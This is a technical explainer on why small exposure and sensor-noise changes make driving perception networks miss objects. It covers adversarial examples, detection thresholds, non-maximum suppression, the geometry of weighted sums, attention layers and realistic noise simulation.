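# How small lighting and sensor-noise changes cause large errors in driving perception models

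## What driving perception models output, and what counts as a small change

A perception model in a self-driving or driver-assistance car is a neural network that identifies objects, lanes, signs or free space from camera, lidar or radar data. Other software uses that output to plan the car's movement. These networks do well on average over large collections of road images, but a small change to any one image can change their output. With a slightly longer exposure or a little more sensor noise, the model may miss a pedestrian it detected one frame earlier. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) lists noise and lighting changes among the variations to which driver-assistance networks are highly sensitive. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues,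 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, also warns of inconsistent predictions after small variations in input.

The concern dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier mislabel it. They found a hard-to-see change for every picture they tried. Over 64 photographs the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. One of their networks, which recognised cars, failed to recognise them in the altered pictures. They called these pictures adversarial examples. Faster ways of computing them followed from 2014, and in 2017 the test generators DeepXplore and DeepTest applied the idea to driving networks. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe this line of work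 as using lighting changes, occlusions, rain and fog. The theory is still unfinished, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to the 2013 observation.

### One frame through the chain

A car's forward camera might capture a frame of a city street at dusk, with a pedestrian in a dark coat at the kerb. Each pixel of the sensor collects light during the exposure, and its reading includes shot noise, the variation caused by the random arrival of photons.

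An image signal processor, in hardware or software, turns the raw sensor readings into the image that the network receives. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), the processor usually subtracts the black level (a pixel's reading in total darkness), fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, applies colour gains, and converts the camera's colours to a standard colour space, in that order. It then narrows the scene's brightness range through tone mapping and reduces the result to 8 bits, often with lossy compression. Cameras commonly set exposure and gains automatically from the content of the frame, so a white van entering the frame can change the pixel values on a pedestrian's coat even when the light on the coat stays the same.

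An object detector proposes many boxes and gives each a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards every box that scores below the detection threshold. Engineers choose this threshold. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video on small computers, uses 0.5, while Vassilev and colleagues at NIST used 0.20 for each detector in their stop-sign tests. Under the NIST scheme, a stop sign that scores 0.21 keeps that score, but one that scores 0.19 counts as zero.

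Lowering the threshold recovers missed objects but also adds false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a rule that kept misses within a fixed limit in every weather condition produced anywhere from 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image. It also points out that the two errors are unequal, since a false alarm may cause a needless slowdown, while a miss can cause a collision and leaves no trace at run time. According to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), the same threshold yields different rates of hits and false alarms once blur, noise or fog changes the images.

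Several of the surviving boxes usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily, which occasionally means deleting a real person who is walking beside another. (DETR, a detector family in the NIST tests, does without this step.)

The next component is the tracker, which links detections across frames and estimates each object's motion. Many trackers require several detections before they report a new object. This filters out false detections but can prolong the effect of a short miss. *Albireo* calls it "detector flicker" when a visible object's score briefly falls below the threshold, and lists lighting change among the causes. A tracker without protection against flicker may delete the object and then treat it as new when it reappears, so one bad frame can leave the object unreported for several. *Albireo*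 keeps a confirmed object for up to two consecutive misses if its last matched detection scored at least 0.5. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) tests trackers against runs of missing detections and against boxes whose centre, orientation and size drift and jitter from frame to frame.

The planner, last in the chain, takes the tracked objects, lanes and free space and chooses a path and a speed.

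An end-to-end driving model replaces most of this with one network that goes from camera frames to a planned path, or straight to steering and speed. It may have no object list or threshold for an engineer to inspect, so any unsteadiness has to show up in its output. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) examined vision-based driving policies of this kind and found that changes in lighting and type of scene were the two main sources of brittleness. When one environmental factor changed, the accuracy of a lightweight convolutional policy fell from 100% to 40.88%, while policies built on features from large pretrained models stayed between roughly 82% and 90% even with three factors changed. Those shifts were large, on the order of day to night, so the results don't show how the same policies respond to a tenth of a stop of exposure.

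### Sensitivity and flips

Write x for an image, x′ for a slightly changed version of it, and f for the model. The sensitivity of the model near x is

size of [f(x′) − f(x)] ÷ size of [x′ − x],

that is, output change divided by input change. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when the exposure shifts by a tenth of a stop (a stop is a doubling or halving of the light), the sensitivity is 2 per stop. The figure belongs to that image and that kind of change. Another frame from the same drive may give a tenth of it. The largest value that the ratio can take over all pairs of inputs has a name, the Lipschitz constant, and Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on it for each layer of an image classifier. They were careful about what such bounds mean: a small one rules adversarial examples out, but a large one does not prove that any exist.

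A flip is a change in a discrete output, such as an object appearing, vanishing or changing class, that a small input change causes. Sensitivity alone does not determine whether a flip occurs, because that also depends on how close the score is to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 removes a detected pedestrian, while a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 changes nothing downstream, though it leaves the score closer to the threshold. *DeepFool* (2015) instead measures the distance to the nearest flip, defining a classifier's robustness at a point as the size of the smallest input change that alters the label.

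In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured how often a model's prediction flips across short sequences of more than 30 frames, each sequence made from a single photograph. In some sequences the brightness increases gradually, and in others each frame has new faint noise. Their flip probability is the share of comparisons in which the predicted class differs. For brightness, they compare each frame with the one before it. For noise, they compare each noisy frame with the clean original, because the noisy frames have no order in time.

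A flip rate is calculated by comparing two outputs of the same model, without using the correct answer, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in every frame has a flip rate of zero. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets two separate requirements, that the prediction stays the same under a tolerable change and that accuracy does not fall. A flip rate also depends on whether it is calculated per trial or per image. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, not driving models, and none of the changes quoted here concern light. Text overlays flipped the answer in about 19% of trials, but almost 24% of images had at least one flip. Across all the kinds of change together, about 38% of images had at least one flip.

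*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) argues that confidence scores cannot show whether a prediction would stay the same after a small, harmless change. Vassilev and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean the disagreement between several models given the same image, which is different from the ratio above.

### How small is small?

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. Most of the literature on adversarial attacks uses pixel difference, such as the root-mean-square change over all pixels, which is easy to compute and works for any kind of change. A camera engineer would rather use physical units, such as stops of exposure, lux of light on the road or photons per pixel, which correspond to conditions a car encounters. A third option is to judge the change by whether a person notices it and whether they can still recognise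 a pedestrian in the image.

The three measures differ, often widely. If a frame brightens by a tenth of a stop, or about 7% more light, a mid-grey pixel rises by about four grey levels out of 256 with a typical display curve. That is 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hardly anyone would notice, but the pixel difference is more than twice the average distortion of the 2013 attacks. Slightly rotating or shifting the whole picture produces a starker mismatch. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that people can barely tell such a copy from the original, though the pixel difference is large, and that a small pixel difference can greatly alter what people see. Physical units can also mislead, because ten extra lux from a shop window is negligible at noon but may double the light on a pedestrian at night.

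Studies with people suggest that pixel difference is a poor measure of how different two images look. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that pixel closeness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that none of the usual pixel norms fits human perception, nor do several more sophisticated measures, including structural similarity and distances inside a deep network. Researchers therefore need to check any measure of visible change against human judgments.

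Hu and colleagues define visual change as 0 when the difference is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise as 1 minus an established image-quality index, so the number rises towards 1 as the picture gets worse. They asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including brightness, contrast and Gaussian noise, and used the results to set the range over which a network's accuracy should hold. For artificial frost, that range extends to a visual change of 0.84, which is heavy frost. Requiring that a person can still recognise the object is a much looser standard than requiring that a person cannot see the difference, and many published results use changes that meet only the looser standard. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, strengthened each perturbation (a defined change to the input, with a stated kind and size) until they could no longer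 understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps, so failures at step five provide little evidence about small changes.

Judging a change by whether people can still see what matters has some official backing. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. UN News (2026) reports that it requires these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The requirement applies to driving as a whole and sets no limit for a single frame, but it makes missing a pedestrian whom any driver would have seen hard to defend. For lighting and noise, it is sensible to state the change in physical units and then confirm that people still see the pedestrian.

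### The same pedestrian, lost in three ways

In the earlier example of the street at dusk, a white van enters the frame and the camera shortens its exposure by a tenth of a stop. The model's score for the pedestrian at the kerb drops from 0.52 to 0.48, which removes her box if the threshold is 0.5. Anyone who compares the two frames side by side can see her in both. This report is mainly about errors of this kind, in which the output changes even though the information is still in the image.

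If the sun is low behind the pedestrian and its glare saturates that part of the image, a person studying the recording would not find her either. This is degraded visibility, a condition such as glare, fog or darkness that removes much of the information in the image. We should expect some loss of performance, and it can be large. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes and measured drops of up to 62.90% at night. The consequence for the pedestrian is the same as with the van, but the remedies differ, because a more stable network still cannot recover an outline that the sensor never recorded. Detecting degraded visibility automatically also takes some care. The prototype in Hüger's *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) identifies glare by the share of bright pixels together with high contrast, which is reasonable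 for the frame as a whole but does not show whether the pedestrian is in the bright part.

In the last version, somebody who knows the network computes a faint pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds it to the image so that her score falls sharply. This attack and the exposure shift both depend on the network amplifying a small difference, but the attack uses an optimiser to find the most damaging change among a vast number, while a passing van alters the image without any such search. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, optimised changes with an average size of 0.058 produced 100% errors in one small network, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, produced none. These networks were tiny by present standards, but an attack's success rate is not a reliable forecast of the errors sensor noise will cause.

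Hendrycks and Dietterich define similar distinctions mathematically. Perturbation robustness is the probability that a model's prediction stays the same under small changes that were not designed to cause errors. Corruption robustness is the model's average accuracy on images with corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, and adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. When they compared classifiers, they found that corruption and perturbation robustness were distinct, so high accuracy on foggy images is not evidence that a model's predictions stay stable under small changes.

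On real roads, fog and small lighting changes can occur together. Thin fog may lower the pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.52, and then the van's tenth-of-a-stop change in exposure is enough to make the model miss her. Comparing two slightly different foggy frames tests the model's sensitivity to small changes, while comparing a foggy frame with a clear one tests the loss from fog.

### Edge cases and the operational design domain

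The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, light and weather in which a driving system is designed to work. Butcher (2022), in *Autonomous vehicle safety standard defines operational design domain for AVs*, treats it as fundamental to safety. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, says earlier definitions were ambiguous and separates the operational domain from the operational design domain.

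An edge case is a rare or extreme situation that a system may encounter in use and that needs deliberate attention in design and testing. "Corner case" is a closely related term that BSI, the British standards body, lists separately. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts corner cases into those in the sensor (such as a dead pixel), those in the scene's content, and those that appear only over time.

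This vocabulary suits the pedestrian missed in low sun, because a manufacturer can recognise the condition in advance and either exclude it from the design domain or slow the car when it occurs. It does not suit the pedestrian missed in the van example. A dry city street at dusk, with a van and a person at the kerb, is an ordinary scene and probably well inside the design domain. No description of roads and weather can distinguish the frame that scores 0.52 from the one that scores 0.48.

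## Why a small image change can produce a large output change

A perception model computes its scores mostly by multiplying inputs by learned weights and adding the results, layer after layer. When a sum covers many pixels, changes too faint to notice can add up and move a score. The effect depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their size, so brightness and sensor noise can have very different effects even when they change each pixel by the same amount. Later layers enlarge or shrink the shift, and if it pushes a pedestrian's score below the detection threshold, the model misses the pedestrian.

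### One sum over 10,000 pixels

Take a patch of 100 by 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so that the number of pixels, d, is 10,000. The sum is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where each x is a pixel value and each w is its weight. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel changes by e = 0.01, which is about two and a half grey levels out of 256.

Raising every pixel with a positive weight by e and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by e shifts s the most. All 10,000 contributions then increase s, by a total of e times the sum of |w|, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0.

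When the noise is random, the effects of individual pixels on the output mostly cancel. If the noise in each pixel is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation e, the output typically shifts by e × √(w₁² + … + w_d²) = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a hundredth of the aligned change. The factor of 100 is √d, so it grows with the number of pixels.

A uniform brightness shift adds the same amount e to every pixel and changes s by e times |sum of w|. If the positive and negative weights balance exactly, s does not change. If 55% of the weights are positive, the sum of w is 55 − 45 = 10 and s changes by 0.1, ten times as much as under noise of the same size.

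Chance would almost never produce an imbalance of 55 to 45. If the signs were random, with positive and negative equally likely, the number of positive weights would typically differ from 5,000 by about 50, and the brightness shift would typically move s by about 0.01, no more than the noise does. The brightness shift has a large effect here because training left the signs imbalanced, as it might in a unit that responds to bright regions.

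A real exposure change multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them. If every value falls by 3%, roughly the effect of a tenth of a stop after a typical display curve, the sum s also falls by 3%. A sum of 5 therefore drops by 0.15, while a sum near zero barely changes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that in the aligned case, a weighted sum of n inputs with an average weight size of m can move by e × m × n, where e is the change to each input. They noted that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should ignore differences below that size, but thousands of them can still add up to a large change in a weighted sum if they line up. In one test, the error rate of a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel moved by 0.25 in the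 worst direction. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily. GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, changed its label for a photograph after a much smaller shift per pixel, equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), small changes can fool a linear classifier that decides by the sign of its sum only if the sum's absolute value is much smaller than the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + w_d²). That length is 1 in the example above.

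### Gains multiply through the layers

The gain of a layer in a deep network is the factor by which it stretches a small difference between two inputs. Gains multiply across layers, so ten layers with a gain of 1.5 each enlarge a difference about 58 times, while ten layers with a gain of 0.9 reduce it to about a third. The gain also depends on the direction of the difference, so one layer may stretch a difference and pass it on in a direction that the next layer shrinks. The difference grows most when every layer stretches it as much as possible and passes it on in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

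Between the sums, many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is exactly one weighted sum plus a constant. If a slight darkening takes a unit's input from 0.02 to −0.03, its output falls from 0.02 to 0, and further darkening has no effect through that unit. At the switch, the network's output changes continuously, but its slope changes abruptly because the network now applies different effective weights to the pixels. The output's sensitivity to pixel changes can therefore differ between two nearly identical frames.

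Normalisation layers rescale the values passed between other layers. In a deployed model, batch normalisation subtracts one constant and divides by another, both stored during training. If the divisor is 0.1, every difference becomes ten times larger. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, uses the mean and spread of the current input instead. This removes any shift shared by all the values in that input, but when their spread is small, it also enlarges the differences between them, including those caused by noise.

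The first rescaling happens before the image enters the network, when software divides each colour channel by a fixed spread. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that sensitivity to raw pixels is at most the network's sensitivity bound for rescaled inputs divided by the smallest spread, so halving that spread doubles the bound for raw pixels. The paper offers this as an explanation for why CLIP vision transformers (image networks that learn by matching pictures to captions) perform poorly under Gaussian noise. However, the bound is only an upper limit, and a trained network could offset a small spread with smaller weights.

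Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, fed a smooth curve of inputs through a network and measured the length of the resulting curve at each layer. A slow exposure sweep over a fixed scene traces such a curve. The length includes all movement, so a score that fluctuates during the sweep adds to it even if the score ends where it began. They concluded that, in networks with random weights, the expected length grows exponentially with depth, as does a small perturbation of the input.

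For ReLU networks this conclusion needs a correction. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the published lower bound had lost a factor of two, a slip that Raghu's group confirmed to them. With the standard random starting weights, the wrong version grows with depth and the right one shrinks. Hanin and colleagues then calculated the expected length itself. For a network with n₀ inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, the ratio of output length to input length is approximately

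√(n_L ÷ n₀) × exp[−⅝ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)],

which falls slightly with every added layer. The reason is that the stretched directions of successive random layers have nothing to do with one another, so the worst-case alignment almost never occurs. Larger weights bring the exponential growth back. Multiplying all weights by c multiplies the length by c to the power of the depth, so weights 10% above the standard would lengthen the path about 117 times over 50 layers.

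Both sets of proofs concern networks before training. Raghu and colleagues also measured two networks during training, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Without batch normalisation, the path grew longer during training. The CIFAR-10 network started outside the exponential regime and entered it because its weights grew. In another CIFAR-10 network, batch normalisation layers shortened the path. The lost factor of two does not affect these measurements, but they come from small classifiers and from paths between unrelated pictures. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide to how a trained driving model responds to a change in exposure.

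### Where a small shift deletes an object

The logit, z, is a detector's last weighted sum for a class. Many detectors convert it to a confidence score with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. If the logit for a pedestrian falls from 1.20 to 1.05 between two frames, the score falls from 0.77 to 0.74. The sigmoid shrinks the change because its slope never exceeds ¼. But with a detection threshold of 0.75, the detector still keeps the pedestrian's box in the first frame and discards it in the second.

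If the sum over 10,000 pixels were this logit, the three kinds of change would need very different sizes to lower it by 0.15:

| Change to the pixels | Shift in the sum when e = 0.01 | e needed for a shift of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the weights | 1.0 | 0.0015 (0.4 of a grey level) |
| Uniform brightness, 55% of weights positive | 0.1 | 0.015 (about 4 grey levels) |
| Independent random noise, typical shift | 0.01 | 0.15 (about 38 grey levels) |

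A tenth of a stop changes a mid-grey pixel by about four grey levels, so in this simple model the exposure change caused by the white van is enough to make the detector miss the pedestrian. Noise with a typical shift of 0.15 would make the picture visibly grainy.

Weaker noise still flips the output occasionally, because it differs in every frame. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a logit of 1.10, which leaves the pedestrian a margin of 0.10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel moves the logit by 0.05 in a typical frame and lowers it by more than 0.10 in about 2% of frames. At 30 frames per second, the model would miss her for a single frame roughly twice every three seconds. A brightness shift instead lowers her score in every frame while the van is in view.

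Real detectors have some protection, because another box on the same person may still score above the threshold. But non-maximum suppression has a sharp limit of its own. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two people walk side by side, each in a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with the boxes level and offset horizontally by s pixels. Their overlap is (40 − s) ÷ (40 + s). At an offset of 14 pixels the overlap is 0.48, and with a suppression limit of 0.5 both boxes survive. At 13 pixels it is 0.51, and the detector deletes the box with the lower score. A one-pixel shift in a box's position can therefore remove a person from the output, even one detected with a confidence score of 0.9 if the other person scored 0.91.

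A small image change can also affect which box the detector keeps when several cover the same object. If two boxes on a pedestrian score 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change may reverse their order, and the detector then keeps a box with different edges. The pedestrian remains in the output, but her apparent position jumps.

### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fool deep networks because the networks are too linear, whereas researchers had first suspected extreme non-linearity. In their view, near-linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce the errors. Their evidence came largely from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. It calculates how the training loss would respond to a change in each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. This is the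 aligned change from the weighted sum, and it should work poorly if the network's slope changes quickly from point to point. With a shift of 0.25 per pixel, the attack made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that errors occurred in long, continuous stretches along the attack direction rather than in scattered pockets, and that different models made the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. They acknowledged that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described their explanation as generally accepted but disputed it.

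*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives the most direct test of whether a network is linear around an image. Its algorithm finds every point on the line between two images where a ReLU network passes from one linear piece to another. The line between an original image and its adversarial copy crossed many pieces, whereas in a network that was linear around the image, both would lie on the same piece. For one group of normally trained networks, the median line in the attack direction crossed pieces 1.36 times as densely as a line in a random direction. The pieces also had different slopes, as the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained against attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, which makes them more linear than normally trained ones.

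This refutes the literal claim that the slope stays constant over the length of an attack, and it suggests that "too linear" is the wrong diagnosis. I don't think it refutes the arithmetic of the weighted sum, because the one-step attack did succeed on the images tested. That attack can work even if the slope varies a good deal along the way, as long as the many small pushes add up to a net shift.

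Linearity explains how thousands of invisible pixel changes can move the score of the pedestrian at dusk, and why a brightness shift can move it more than noise. But a purely linear model has the same sensitivity everywhere, so linearity doesn't explain why the next frame of the same drive might be ten times less sensitive. Sensitivity can vary like this only if the network has units that switch on and off, or layers that rescale according to their input. A steep enough network can turn a small image change into a large drop in the pedestrian's score, but the score still falls continuously. She disappears from the output only when a threshold or a suppression limit removes her detection.

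### From random noise to the nearest error

Sensor noise is random, so engineers care how the errors it causes relate to the nearest error that a deliberate search could find. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. In the table above, shifting the logit by 0.15 takes a distance of 0.15 for the aligned change, 1.5 for brightness and about 15 for noise.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that a large gap like this hundredfold one between noise and the aligned change is general. To change the label, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes it, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. This result holds for linear classifiers, and for others if the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is nearly flat. For the ImageNet photograph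 classifiers tested in the paper, √d is about 400, which explains why a very small aligned change can cause an error in a picture that tolerates visible grain.

They also considered changes that are mostly random but slightly chosen, made by picking m random directions and searching for the worst combination of them. The required length then drops to √(d/m) times the nearest distance, which is ten times when m is 1% of d. They tested the formula on four classifiers with 1,000 images each, and the average measured distance was within about 10% of the prediction. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise and confirmed it on deep image classifiers.

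This theory suits sensor noise better than lighting. Exposure, colour balance and a gradual fall-off of light across the scene give only a handful of directions. If they were random, the formula for three directions in 10,000 dimensions would make them nearly harmless, with a required length of 58 times the nearest distance. But learned weights can favour particular kinds of lighting change, and in the worked example the brightness shift needed only ten times. (A later section covers searches for the lighting changes that do most harm.)

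Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the relation in the other direction, to predict the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If a share μ of noisy copies causes errors, and the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel, a flat boundary must lie at a distance of

−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 this gives 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, lies 5.54 away. So an error in one noisy copy out of a hundred implies another error more than 20 times closer to the clean image.

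Most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images that Ford and colleagues examined fell near this prediction. They took this to mean that adversarial examples are no closer than one would expect from the noise results. Individual images can stray from the prediction, so the noise test is a reasonable guide for a whole data set but a weak one for a single frame. For one ImageNet photograph, the formula predicted that the nearest error of a particular class was at a distance of 0.246. A search for that class found an error at 0.189, but a search that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024.

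This finding and Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding of many linear pieces can both be true of the same network. Fawzi and Ford tested the shape of the boundary, while Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the slope of the function on the way to it. For example, a steeply curved function of one weighted sum still has a perfectly flat boundary.

A second result in Ford and colleagues' paper holds for any network. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies cause errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an image that causes an error. This is somewhat relevant at night, because a frame from a dark street is already a noisy copy of the scene. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel, but shot noise is stronger in bright pixels, so the theorem applies only approximately to camera frames.

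A model can also become more stable under noise without becoming more stable under lighting changes. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on images with added Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on noisy test images rose from 40.3% to 67.5%. Its accuracy under brightness changes barely changed, from 68.6% to 68.8%, and it fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in artificial fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under reduced contrast. This is unsurprising given the weighted sum, because the effect of noise depends on the sum of squared weights, while the effect of brightness depends on their signed sum. Training can reduce the first without changing the second. However, many of these test changes were severe, so part of the accuracy loss in fog and low contrast reflects missing information.

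At the strongest noise setting in the paper, the noise-trained classifier correctly classified 57% of the noisy images when it received them directly, but 10% after JPEG compression, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Noise tests on stored, compressed images may therefore produce quite different results from tests on the images that a car's network receives on the road.

### Attention layers and recent theory

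Much of the evidence comes from older convolutional networks, but many newer perception models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention layers replace each patch's values with a weighted average over all patches. Each layer computes the weights from the image by taking dot products between patches and passing them through a softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. A lighting change therefore alters both the values and the weights used to average them. For example, the average for a patch on a pedestrian's coat may start to give more weight to patches on the van beside it.

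*LipShiFT* (2025) points out that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant (the upper limit on sensitivity). Attention uses dot products, which multiply one part of the input by another, so their slope grows with the size of the input. Pixel values have a limited range, so a trained model's sensitivity is still finite on any road image, but the lack of a general limit makes guaranteed bounds harder to obtain.

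*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax step can pass on at most half of any change in its inputs, a tighter limit than the value of 1 that several earlier papers had assumed. In tests on three vision transformers with up to 632 million parameters, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all layers and images stayed below ½. Any amplification must therefore come from the dot products and the layers around them. Amplification also depends on the image, since the local bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) changes with how the layer spreads its attention over the patches.

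*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured local sensitivity by randomly changing each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. Differential attention, which computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other, was the most sensitive of the attention types compared. Deeper models had higher average sensitivity per layer, but later layers were often less sensitive than earlier ones, so the perturbation did not simply compound from layer to layer. These figures are probably underestimates because random changes seldom hit the worst direction.

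Theorists still disagree about the cause. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that adversarial examples become consistently easier to construct as the number of inputs rises, but did not settle whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks. The weighted sum shows why these explanations are hard to separate, since extra pixels do harm only in combination with the weights the network has learned. Suppose a camera with twice the resolution in each direction provides 40,000 pixels for the same patch. If training halves each weight, the aligned shift doubles to 2.0 and the brightness shift to 0.2, while the noise shift stays at 0.01. If training quarters each weight, the aligned and brightness shifts stay at their original values and the noise shift halves.

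The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain errors on real images by itself. The relevant theorems assume data spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not distributed that way. According to another family of theories, networks work well on natural images and fail just outside them, where they have seen no training examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that earlier experiments also found adversarial examples among natural-looking images. It proposes instead that the set of images a network accepts as one concept has far too many dimensions. The objection is especially relevant to lighting, because a street photographed a tenth of a stop darker is still an ordinary photograph.

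## Choosing realistic lighting and noise changes to test

To measure how often a passing van makes a detector miss the pedestrian at the kerb, an engineer has to reproduce the van's effect on the image. Subtracting a few grey levels from a stored picture is easy but gets several things wrong, because the van changes the light before the sensor measures it and before the image signal processor processes the result.

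A sounder procedure starts by listing what varies in the operational design domain. For a city at dusk, that might include headlamps, shop windows, LED signs and sensor temperature. The engineer then describes each variation in physical units, such as stops, photoelectrons or kelvin, and applies it where it arises in the imaging chain. Shadows change the light in the scene, flare arises in the lens, and shot noise arises in the pixel. The image signal processor then acts on all of them together. Finally, the engineer compares the resulting images with real captures from the same camera.

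### Counting photoelectrons

A pixel converts a share of the photons that reach it into electrons, known as photoelectrons. If it collects N of them on average, shot noise makes the count vary with a standard deviation of √N. The readout circuit adds read noise with a standard deviation of r electrons. Independent variances add, so

signal-to-noise ratio = N ÷ √(N + r²).

For r = 3, the ratio is about 100 at N = 10,000 and 9.6 at N = 100. Read noise hardly matters in either case, because r² is only 9, but it dominates in the darkest parts of a frame. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), a physics-based simulation of driving at night and in tunnels, estimates that large areas of a night scene give a small pixel only a few dozen photons in a 16 ms exposure. Even if 30 photons each freed an electron, the ratio would be 4.8.

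Many tests instead add Gaussian noise of one strength to every pixel of the finished image. This is a tolerable approximation of the noise in a daylight frame before denoising, provided the strength is right. It would be wrong for raw data, where noise varies with brightness. If white corresponds to 10,000 photoelectrons and a dark coat to 100, the noise is about 100 electrons on white and 10 on the coat. A typical display curve is close to a square root, which evens out most of this difference, leaving about 1.2 grey levels of noise on white and 1.5 on the coat.

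Tests usually add far too much noise. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the formulas for Hendrycks and Dietterich's noise filters, which start at a standard deviation of 0.08, or 20 grey levels. A mid-grey pixel would be that noisy only if white corresponded to about 60 photoelectrons. The shot-noise filter starts at 60 counts for white, and it draws those counts from finished pixel values instead of the light itself. Even the mildest settings therefore resemble night frames without denoising, and a model that fails on them may still be stable by day. A fixed noise strength also doesn't reproduce how a camera's noise grows as the light fades.

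The image signal processor also changes the noise. Demosaicing, which fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure, spreads one pixel's error to its neighbours. Tone curves that brighten shadows also brighten the noise in them, and compression removes fine grain. *Neural Camera Simulators* (2021) describes noise in finished images as very complicated because of such processing, while noise in raw data is well understood. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022), the noise left in real images after processing and downsizing was below half a grey level, so the baseline simulation omitted it.

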